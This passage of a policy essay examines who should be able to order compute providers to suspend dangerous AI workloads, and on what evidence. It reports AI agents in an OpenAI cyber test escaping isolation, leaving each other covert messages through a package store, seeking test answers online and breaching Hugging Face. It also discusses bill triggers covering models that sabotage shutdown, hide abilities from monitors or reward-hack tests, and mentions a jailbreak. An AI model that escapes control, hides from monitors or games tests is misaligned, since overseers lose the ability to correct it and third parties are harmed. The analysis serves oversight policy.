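Compute providers would receive far fewer complaints than Google, so their staff could investigate each one. Urban and colleagues found that most hosts with few complaints still relied on people to review them. But while a host can open a web page and read it, as one Dutch provider did, a bare-metal provider cannot look inside a workload, so it would have to rely heavily on what the customer told it.

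A message from a Hotmail address is unlikely to make a provider suspend Anthropic's workloads, because a frontier developer would certainly respond to it and the provider would want to keep the developer's rent. A provider might even be too slow to believe a genuine warning about such a large customer.

Small customers would be much more exposed to mistaken suspension. Suppose a university group pays $3,840 a day to rent 64 chips, at $2.50 an hour each, to test a copy of a published model. If the provider faces a penalty of $10 million a day for leaving a dangerous workload running, and would owe only the rent for a mistaken suspension, it would lose less on average by suspending the group once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.04%. For the customer with 100,000 chips, the threshold is 37.5%. Over-suspension, like de-risking by banks, would fall mostly on the customers who bring in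 the least revenue.

Even a large developer needs a quick way to object to a suspension. Copyright law's waiting period is ten business days, or two weeks. A wait that long would cost the customer with 100,000 chips $84 million in rent, which would make winning the objection almost pointless.

The number of mistaken suspensions is also a poor measure of their harm. Removing one lawful video affects its owner and its viewers, but suspending one workload can cut off a service with millions of users. Those users would have no equivalent of a counter-notice. They can lose access even when officials want a narrower restriction, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026.

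The claimed danger is a reason to tolerate more mistaken halts. If a mistaken one-day halt costs $16 million, preventing $1 billion of damage would justify about 62 of them. By that standard, a system in which 28.4% of complaints were questionable would perform very well, even if all the questionable ones were wrong.

That calculation assumes that the claimed danger is real, but a complainant can easily exaggerate it. Nearly every host that Urban and colleagues interviewed had seen people abuse copyright complaints, for instance to harass competitors or silence critics. A company would gain far more from stopping a rival's AI service than from removing its web page. Providers should therefore confirm who is complaining and contact the customer through a channel that both sides have tested, unless they can already see an attack from their own network. A penalty for false complaints should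 apply only to deliberate lies, so that honest researchers who make a mistake are not deterred from reporting again.

Germany's choice to penalize systematic failure would be hard to copy directly, because a compute provider might face one real emergency in ten years, which is too few to show a pattern of bad decisions. Instead, a regulator could check in advance whether the provider has trained staff on call and a working way to reach its customers, and reserve the largest penalties for providers that neglect those preparations or knowingly ignore an attack.

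## Who should be able to order a suspension?

A compute provider can carry out a genuine order within minutes, even if it knows nothing about the model. Deciding who should have the power to issue orders is harder. That person or body must be able to act within hours, understand evidence about AI, and resist pressure from both the developer and the developer's rivals. It must also be hard for the government to use against a company it dislikes.

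No candidate does well on every criterion. The best arrangement is probably for a federal official to order a suspension immediately and then have to justify it to a judge. Auditors and providers would supply evidence.

| Candidate | Where the idea appears | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet secretary | FRONTIER Act; NC12 in Britain | Hours | Depends on the department | Low | Punishing a disfavored company |
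| Cyber agency | H.R. 9917, under Homeland Security | Hours | Strong on attacks, weaker on models | Low | Punishing a disfavored company |
| Federal judge | Anthropic's draft bill | Hours to days | Relies on what the parties present | High | Acting too late |
| State government | California's November 2026 proposals | Hours | Still developing | Independent of Washington | Conflicting orders |
| Independent auditor | No proposal, except as a source of referrals | Up to three days to refer | Strong on models | Weak if the developer pays | Leniency |
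| Compute provider | Contracts like AWS's | Minutes | Strong on its own network, weak on models | Weak | Harming a competitor or protecting revenue |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a frontier developer to withdraw its models, without a statute written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, the jailbreak would have let Fable 5 users find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them.

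The department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. These are usually imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department act quickly. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without a hearing, and the act exempts its decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action.

Export controls are a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model, however. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the directive did not apply to Americans. It is also debatable whether a foreigner who uses Claude receives an export, because the user gets the model's answers but not the model itself. The Remote Access Security Act responds to a similar doubt about renting chips through the cloud.

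The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argued that President Trump had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. The Institute for Law & AI thought the decision itself might have been wise if the vulnerability was serious enough. But it called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and said that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework.

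Outsiders still cannot judge how serious the vulnerability was, because the government presented its evidence verbally and the two sides gave conflicting accounts. Maldonado cites reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and also worked on other companies' models, and that nobody had ever shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result.

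The directive took both models offline for everyone because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after two and a half weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the directive, but Mythos 5 returned only to about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado argues that this tiered access proves a narrower measure was available from the start. The two sides settled the dispute in private letters, so other developers still do not know what prompted the government to act or what satisfied it.

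The case is less informative about compute providers. Amazon and other clouds resell Claude, and their copies presumably went offline too, since Anthropic withdrew the models everywhere. Maldonado describes no separate order to a cloud company, and the government would not have needed one while Anthropic cooperated. If Anthropic had refused, each cloud would have had to decide whether hosting the models broke the law. Export rules forbid a company from servicing a controlled item when it knows that a violation is about to occur, but a cloud's lawyers could have disputed whether a hosted model fits that description.

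### Could a president use the power to punish a company?

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when the directive arrived. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. A federal judge in California later ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found the department was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing the administration's position in contract negotiations.

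The ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it does not show that the June directive was also retaliation, but it does show that the risk of abuse is real. An official with a personal or political grievance could describe it as a security concern, and a compute provider would have no way to tell. A developer would also have reason to give in to an administration's demands on other subjects if that administration could switch off its models overnight.

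Some of this danger comes from secrecy, which a statute can reduce. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, the Commerce Secretary would have had to give a preliminary written basis for the order and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic would also have had a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. But officials might have avoided these requirements by saying that their concern was foreign access, because the act's exclusivity clause covers only imminent catastrophes.

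### A cabinet secretary or a cyber agency

Under H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

CISA has experience with urgent disconnections. On December 13, 2020, it ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network management product that hackers had compromised, and to report back by noon the next day. Its staff would find an AI agent breaking into hospitals a fairly familiar problem. But CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and its skills are less relevant when a model hides its abilities from its developer, which is also a ground for an order under H.R. 9917.

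The consultation requirement is sensible for an investigation that takes days. But in an emergency at 2 a.m., the Secretary could have to wait for two other departments, because the bill makes no exception if one of them does not answer. A better rule would let the Secretary act first and consult within a few hours.

The July FRONTIER Act, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Commerce already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, so it has a better claim to AI expertise than Homeland Security. It also has a mission to promote American business, which could make it slow to act against a successful exporter, although in June it acted within days of a launch.

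The president can dismiss both secretaries, so neither is independent. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would stop the president from using another legal power to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but not from telling the Commerce Secretary what to do. The clause would still be useful, because one office would make every such decision and give written reasons, and a provider would know that a similar demand from the Pentagon or the White House was not a valid order.

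A law should also name deputies who can sign if the secretary is ill or traveling. Otherwise, a provider that receives an order from an assistant secretary could spend the first hour of an emergency asking lawyers whether that person had the authority to issue it.

### Asking a judge first

On June 10, two days before the Commerce directive, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). That autumn the company circulated a draft bill to congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. The 37-page document does not mention Anthropic (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026), but the company confirmed in a statement that the bill represented its proposals (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

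The draft would move the decision from the executive branch to a judge:

- The Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.
- The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
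- The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model.
- The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
- A first suspension could last 45 days.
- State legislatures and state courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft still had blanks for some penalties and time limits, but safety advocates objected strongly anyway. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act, and arguably harder than under current law.

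Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft bill tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. In the earlier example, a three-day halt was worthwhile once the probability of danger passed about 3%, because a dangerous workload would do $1 billion of damage. If the judge ignored that damage, the threshold would rise to 100%. A judge would probably not read the bill so literally, since it allows a suspension only for catastrophic risks. But a developer's lawyers would argue for that reading, and Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence.

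Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on October 20 that the company would rewrite the part on overriding state law. Anthropic made no similar promise about the judge's role, although Cimino said it would keep discussing the subject.

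Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. If so, Commerce could still send the developer a letter, as it did in June, and it would presumably do that rather than try to persuade a skeptical judge.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, thinks the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. Cimino had used workplace safety law to defend the draft, but Mowshowitz points out that this law works much as he proposes. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal judge to stop work that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, but only for up to five days. Anthropic could therefore answer much of the criticism by changing its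 draft to let a judge issue a similar emergency order.

A court order naming the provider would also satisfy a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, but a secretary's order addressed only to the developer might not. And a judge has much less reason than a cabinet secretary to favor or punish a particular company.

Surveillance law offers a way to combine the two. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorize foreign intelligence surveillance immediately but must apply to the special surveillance court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order immediately but require a petition to a judge in much less than seven days. The government would not have to wait for a judge while a model attacked hospitals, and a company that the president disliked would get an independent decision without having to sue.

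### What could a state do?

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study a kill switch for frontier AI by November 16, 2026. The state's proposals followed on November 18 and would allow emergency shutdowns. By contrast, Anthropic's October draft would let only a federal court suspend a model for catastrophic risk.

California is a better candidate than most states to order suspensions. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, so the state has jurisdiction over both companies even when their models run elsewhere. Under SB 53, developers must already report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires and is used to responding at night.

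A state could order a suspension when the federal government would not. If a president were close to a developer's owner, federal officials might hesitate to stop that developer's model. A governor would not face that pressure but might face local pressure. In California, for example, AI companies employ many people and pay a lot of tax.

A state may have difficulty suspending a model because the machines running it are often in another state. California could order Anthropic to stop a model, but if Anthropic did not cooperate, California would have trouble enforcing an order against SpaceX's data center in Memphis. Tennessee could order the data center to shut down but might have no one qualified to decide whether to do so. If several states had these powers, a provider could face one order to stop a workload and another to keep it running because a hospital depended on it.

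Federal law could also override a state's power, although the July FRONTIER Act would probably not affect a shutdown power. Cimino said that Anthropic would make clearer that states keep a role in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". This describes a duty to have that capacity, which would not necessarily let a state official order the developer to use it.

States might do more good by requiring in-state data centers to maintain a tested way to suspend workloads, and by asking a federal official to issue the suspension order. A state could keep its own emergency power for when the danger is local or the federal government does not respond.

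### Auditors and providers

Auditors may know more about a model than anyone else outside the developer. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators the same 72-hour limit. At the $10 million an hour assumed earlier, 72 hours of damage comes to $720 million. An auditor that has decided the danger is imminent should be able to call an official the same day and send the paperwork later.

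The referral duty also has a gap, because it applies only to auditors of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Secretary could suspend a smaller developer's model, but no auditor would have to warn the Secretary about it.

No one appears to have proposed letting auditors issue suspension orders. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks. An auditor that shut down a client's model would struggle to find another client. The Constitution may also be an obstacle, because in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some private coal companies set binding rules for others.

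Compute providers can act quickly, which is a good reason to let them place a short hold on a workload, but not to let them make the final decision. They have the conflicts of interest described earlier, and no provider can give orders to another.

### Earlier fears of a kill switch

One U.S. precedent for emergency shutdown powers is section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close radio stations during a war or national emergency. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress extended it to let the president also close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or threat of war. The president decides when these conditions exist, and no judge or agency has to agree beforehand.

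A data center connected to the internet by cable might count as a wire communication facility. If it does, the section already allows a president to shut it down during a threat of war, although the section has nothing to do with AI. A shutdown would stop every customer's workload along with the dangerous one. The section expressly protects telephone and telegraph companies when they give priority to government messages, but it does not clearly protect a company that closes a facility.

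In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and let a new center in the Department of Homeland Security impose emergency measures on critical infrastructure companies. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch" and feared that a president would use it to silence critics. The sponsors replied that section 606 already gave the president a cruder power and that their bill would require the least disruptive measures that would work.

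The sponsors' legal argument was reasonable, but it did not help them much. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, which made a similar shutdown in the United States much easier to picture. The next month the senators introduced a new version that expressly denied any official the authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither bill.

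Opponents of an AI suspension law may make the same objection, and the June directive makes the sponsors' reply stronger than it was in 2010. An administration that wants to stop a model and has no suitable new statute will look for an old one. A law that names one official, limits orders to particular workloads and rules out other legal routes would leave the government with less discretion than it has now. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would prevent a president from using section 606 against a frontier developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could reduce the remaining fear by also barring orders that close a whole data center when the provider can isolate the dangerous workload.

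### How would a provider know that an order was real?

An emergency power would attract impostors. In 2021, hackers obtained customer data from Apple and Meta by sending forged emergency requests that seemed to come from the police. Some criminals send such requests from hacked government email accounts, so a real government address is weak evidence that a request is real. A forged suspension order could be worth far more than customer data to someone who had bet against the developer's shares.

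The July bills do little to help a provider detect a forged order. Because provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act need not be public, a provider that received one by email might have no official copy to compare it with. The provider could ask its customer, the developer, whether the order was genuine, but a developer that wanted to keep its workloads running would have a reason to say no.

A workable procedure would begin long before any emergency:

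1. The agency and each large provider exchange the names and telephone numbers of people on duty at all hours, and test them regularly.
2. The agency signs each order with a digital key that the provider already has on file. The Federal Emergency Management Agency uses digital certificates in a similar way to check who is sending a public warning.
3. The order has a serial number, cites the law behind it, and identifies the account or machines and the time by which they must stop.
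4. The provider calls the agency back on the number it has on file, never on one in the message, and reads out the serial number.
5. A second employee confirms the details before anyone stops the machines.
6. The provider reports to the agency and tells the customer what it has done.

The provider may need to act before the return call is complete. If the call takes 15 minutes, the order is genuine and the model is doing $10 million of damage an hour, waiting costs $2.5 million. If the order is forged, suspending the 100,000-chip cluster for 15 minutes costs the customer about $170,000 in rent and revenue, plus up to $250,000 of lost work if the job could not save its state. On these figures, the provider should suspend before calling if it thinks there is more than about a one in seven chance that the order is genuine. An order with a valid digital signature would easily meet that threshold,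 but an email from an unknown sender would not. The calculation leaves out harm to the model's users, so a provider should be more careful if it knows that a hospital depends on the service.

Export regulations offer a precedent for letting a spoken order take effect before the written version arrives. When the US Commerce Department tells a company orally that it needs a license, a senior official must follow up with a signed notice within two working days.

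These checks confirm who sent an order but cannot prevent an honest mistake. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency used the proper system to warn residents of an incoming missile when there was none, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An agency that can order a suspension should therefore have a cancellation message ready that providers can verify as quickly as the original order.

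### What should a provider do with an informal request?

Officials sometimes contact a provider informally instead of issuing an order. In late November 2010, Senator Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon about WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables from Amazon's servers. Amazon removed the site the next day. The company denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Lieberman had no legal power to order the removal, and there was no order for WikiLeaks to challenge in court.

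The courts have set some limits on this kind of pressure. In 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. Both companies cut it off within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court told the sheriff to stop, because he was using threats to suppress speech he could not ban directly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech.

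These cases would help a developer whose provider dropped it because officials disliked its public statements. They would be less useful if an official had warned the provider about a real attack, since officials are allowed to share information and try to persuade. The provider might find it hard to tell such a warning from pressure over the developer's speech, particularly if the official's agency was also a cloud customer.

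A provider should treat an informal request as a tip. It can ask the caller what the evidence is, check its own network for signs of an attack, contact the customer, and ask the customer to save its work in case of a suspension. If the provider's own checks support the warning and its contract allows a suspension, as AWS's standard terms would, it can suspend on its own authority and should tell the customer that the decision was its own.

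If the contract forbids a suspension, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does, the provider should ask for a formal order. If the agency has followed the procedure above, a caller with the power to issue an order can do so within the hour. Callers who lack that power can take the evidence to an official who has it. In either case, the provider should record who called, when, and what they asked for, and give the customer a copy unless the law forbids it. A developer in WikiLeaks' position could then at least ask a court whether the official had exceeded their authority.

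## How much evidence should a suspension require?

An official who receives a warning from a provider, a victim or an auditor has to decide whether it justifies stopping the workload. If the law requires strong proof, a dangerous model may keep running while officials gather it, but if weak proof is enough, most of the workloads they stop may turn out to be harmless. Of the two July bills, H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after something has gone wrong, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act beforehand.

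### After an incident, or before one?

Under H.R. 9917, from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model's conduct, which its developer or operator did not intend, kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
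- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a model in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

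This trigger is too narrow for some dangers. If a developer's tests showed that a model already on sale could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait until people died or one of the other incidents occurred. The bill does mention evidence of "a credible risk", but only as something to consider when writing the rules on shutdown capability.

The fourth event, by contrast, is very broad. An AI agent asked to fix software may instead alter the tests so that the broken software passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as present in all current frontier language models. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary find a loss-of-control scenario at almost any developer at almost any time. The response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would probably overturn a full shutdown over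 a faked test result, but the model could be offline for weeks before the ruling.

The FRONTIER Act, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

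The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", but it applies the word to the risk, not to the harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Government lawyers could use that reading to justify stopping the training of a model that, once finished, might help someone build a weapon. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to narrow the power. Congress could avoid this dispute by allowing an emergency suspension only if the harm could happen before officials had time to use an ordinary procedure.

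The table applies both triggers to four situations, assuming that the bills cover the companies involved.

| Situation | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model on sale can help an amateur make a pathogen | No, because no incident has occurred | Yes, if the help is not publicly available |
| A model hides an ability from its monitors but has done no harm | Yes, outside testing | Only if the ability creates a catastrophic risk |
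| A model's mistake did $150 million of damage, and the developer has fixed the fault | Yes | No, unless a catastrophic risk remains |
| Agents in a developer's own test break into another company | Unclear, because of the testing exclusion | Only if they could cause a catastrophe |

### How much proof does each bill require?

The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence as a case proceeds. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", before the department has completed any technical assessment. A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, it must also apply them.

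A developer that asks for a hearing on a provisional order may see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must then show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, officials presented their evidence orally.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence." Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending government contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, which is less than proof at trial but more than an uncorroborated accusation. If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, an anonymous tip alone would not be enough, but one that matched a provider's network records might be.

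The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, which makes the hearing a weaker safeguard. A court reviewing a final order can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a lenient test for the government.

H.R. 9917 sets no standard of proof. If the company asks for reconsideration, the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused.

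### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose a workload has probability p of causing harm H, and halting it costs C and prevents a share r of the harm. On average, the halt prevents prH of harm, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than C/(rH).

The earlier threshold of about 3% for a three-day halt was based on the assumptions that the halt would prevent all the harm and would cost nothing if the workload was dangerous. This formula counts the cost whether or not the workload is dangerous, because the machines stand idle either way. It also accounts for the possibility that the halt comes too late or misses some copies of the model.

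The table uses the customer with 100,000 chips, whose rent is $6 million a day. It assumes that a halt of any length prevents half the harm, which overstates the benefit of the shortest halts.

| Length of halt | Rent | Probability needed if the harm is $1 billion | Probability needed if the harm is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $250,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 day | $6 million | 1.2% | 12% |
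| 3 days | $18 million | 3.6% | 36% |
| 45 days | $270 million | 54% | Never worth it |

Rent understates the cost of a suspension. If C is instead the customer's lost revenue, at about $10 million a day, the threshold for the $1 billion danger rises to 6% for a three-day suspension and 90% for a 45-day one.

A modest suspicion can therefore justify a short halt, but a long halt needs much better evidence. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern only roughly, because a provisional order can last 45 days on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the danger passes, so the 54% threshold applies only to a decision to keep the workload off for all 45 days. But a department that stopped looking for evidence after the first week could still keep the order in force.

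The estimate of harm matters as much as the probability. Doubling the estimated harm halves the probability that officials need to justify a suspension, and the harm is easy to exaggerate. If an official claimed that a model could do $10 trillion of damage, a three-day halt would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.00036%. Nobody can distinguish a risk that small from no risk. The law should therefore require some specific evidence of danger, however large the claimed harm, and make officials write down the harm they expect and how likely they think it is.

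### Why would most alarms be false?

Even an accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, of which two are dangerous. Its alarm flags 90% of dangerous workloads and 1% of harmless ones. On average, the alarm will flag 1.8 dangerous workloads and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged workloads will be dangerous.

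Based on the rent figures, that is enough to justify halting a large workload for one day to prevent $1 billion of damage, but not for three days. If the cost is lost revenue, even a one-day halt is not quite justified.

Requiring a second test to confirm the first can make alarms much more reliable. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both tests will flag, on average, 1.6 dangerous workloads and only one harmless one. About 62% of these double alarms will be real, which is more than a 45-day halt requires based on the rent figures. However, requiring both tests to agree raises the share of dangerous workloads missed from 10% to 19%.

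In practice, separate alarms will often be wrong for the same reason. A security company testing its clients' defenses with their permission could set off any number of alarms for attack traffic. Phoning the customer might be a better second check than adding more software, although a developer that has lost control of its systems could honestly give the wrong answer.

The base rate, meaning the share of workloads that are dangerous, also varies. If one in 50 workloads in some risky category were dangerous, about 65% of the same alarm's alerts would be correct. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability may belong in such a category, but they would also set off more false alarms, because a model doing what the test requires looks like an attacker.

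All these rates are invented. No one knows how many frontier workloads are dangerous, and providers have had too few real emergencies to measure how often their alarms catch one. A regulator could still require providers to measure their false alarm rate by running the alarm on ordinary workloads without suspending any.

### What can a provider see, and what may it look at?

Providers could make fewer mistakes if they looked more closely at their customers' work, but technology and constitutional law both limit what they can see. Lu (2025) reports in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Google promotes confidential computing for AI.

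That leaves the billing and usage records described earlier. Lu found no public indication that the large cloud providers also examine the models their customers train.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not apply to a company that searches for its own reasons, but it does if the company acts as the government's agent. Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide when that happens.

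The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them but does not require the services to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. Lu argues that a law requiring compute providers to report dangers they already know about would probably be treated the same way. A law requiring providers to inspect training data would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because providers do not inspect it now and would struggle to show a business reason for doing so.

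Officials may also repeat a company's search without a warrant, but not go beyond it. If software flags a workload, an official may need a warrant to open the customer's data before any employee has looked at it. In similar cases about flagged images, two federal appeals courts have held that officials needed a warrant, and two others have disagreed. Having an employee review each alarm would catch some of the mistakes and make it easier for officials to use the evidence.

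Billing and usage records have less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people cannot expect privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat computing records similarly but to keep protecting encrypted content. Courts disagree about whether customers give up that protection by accepting a company's terms of service.

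A provider may have its own constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks the government could require providers to report plain facts, such as the length of a training run. Requiring a provider to judge whether a model could serve a malicious purpose might face stricter review, because that judgment is partly opinion.

These limits matter less once an emergency has begun. Courts allow searches without a warrant when officials have no time to get one. But that exception would not justify constantly inspecting everyone's workloads to find out whether an emergency exists.

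A suspension law will therefore depend mostly on records that are much better at revealing a cyberattack than a model's dangerous abilities. Lu leaves open how a provider or a government could reliably tell whether someone is training a model for malicious purposes. Evidence of dangerous abilities will have to come from the developer, its employees or its auditors.

### Who knew what in the Hugging Face breach?

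The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how evidence can be scattered among companies. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. Its agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they used an internal store of software packages to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test.

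The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Each company had an interest in defending its own response.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and instances of prohibited internet access | No one outside appears to have known |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it | No one outside appears to have known |
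| July 5–7 | Responders found that agents had taken over the package store, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests | The software's maker learned of one flaw on July 6 |
| July 11–13 | The tests continued | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week |
| July 16–17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents but did not know which model they used |
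| July 19 | A new alert arrived, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later | Hugging Face still did not know the source |
| July 20 | OpenAI matched stolen credentials and realized that its agents were probably responsible | Hugging Face learned of the connection |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model involved | The public had known since July 21 |

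Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI first messaged Hugging Face on July 16, but OpenAI gives the date as July 17.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events as evidence of an attack but could not name the source. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI knew that its agents had broken out of their restrictions before, but did not know that they were attacking Hugging Face.

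The law should therefore treat the existence of a danger and its source as separate questions. Suppose an official is 95% sure that an attack is real but only 40% sure that, if it is real, it comes from one developer's machines. Suspending those machines then has at most a 38% chance of stopping the attack. On the earlier figures, that would justify a three-day suspension but not a 45-day one. Neither July bill sets a separate standard for identifying the source, although an order under the FRONTIER Act must name the developer and the model.

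The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing, and used it to reach other systems. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had left the application open to the internet without a login and had designed it to run code from anyone. Strangers' code running there would have looked normal. Modal also stressed that the attackers had not compromised its own platform. Suspending the application would have closed one of the agents' routes, but also interrupted service for a customer who had done nothing malicious.

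OpenAI could have acted sooner, at little cost. Suppose pausing the test for a day on June 27 would have cost $500,000 and prevented half of a possible $100 million loss. The pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of that loss was at least 1%. The figures are invented, but responders had already confirmed that agents were using the package store as a route through the network. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signs.

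OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company built the monitoring after learning what had gone wrong, so the result does not show how well the monitoring would catch other kinds of failure.

### Would either bill have allowed an order?

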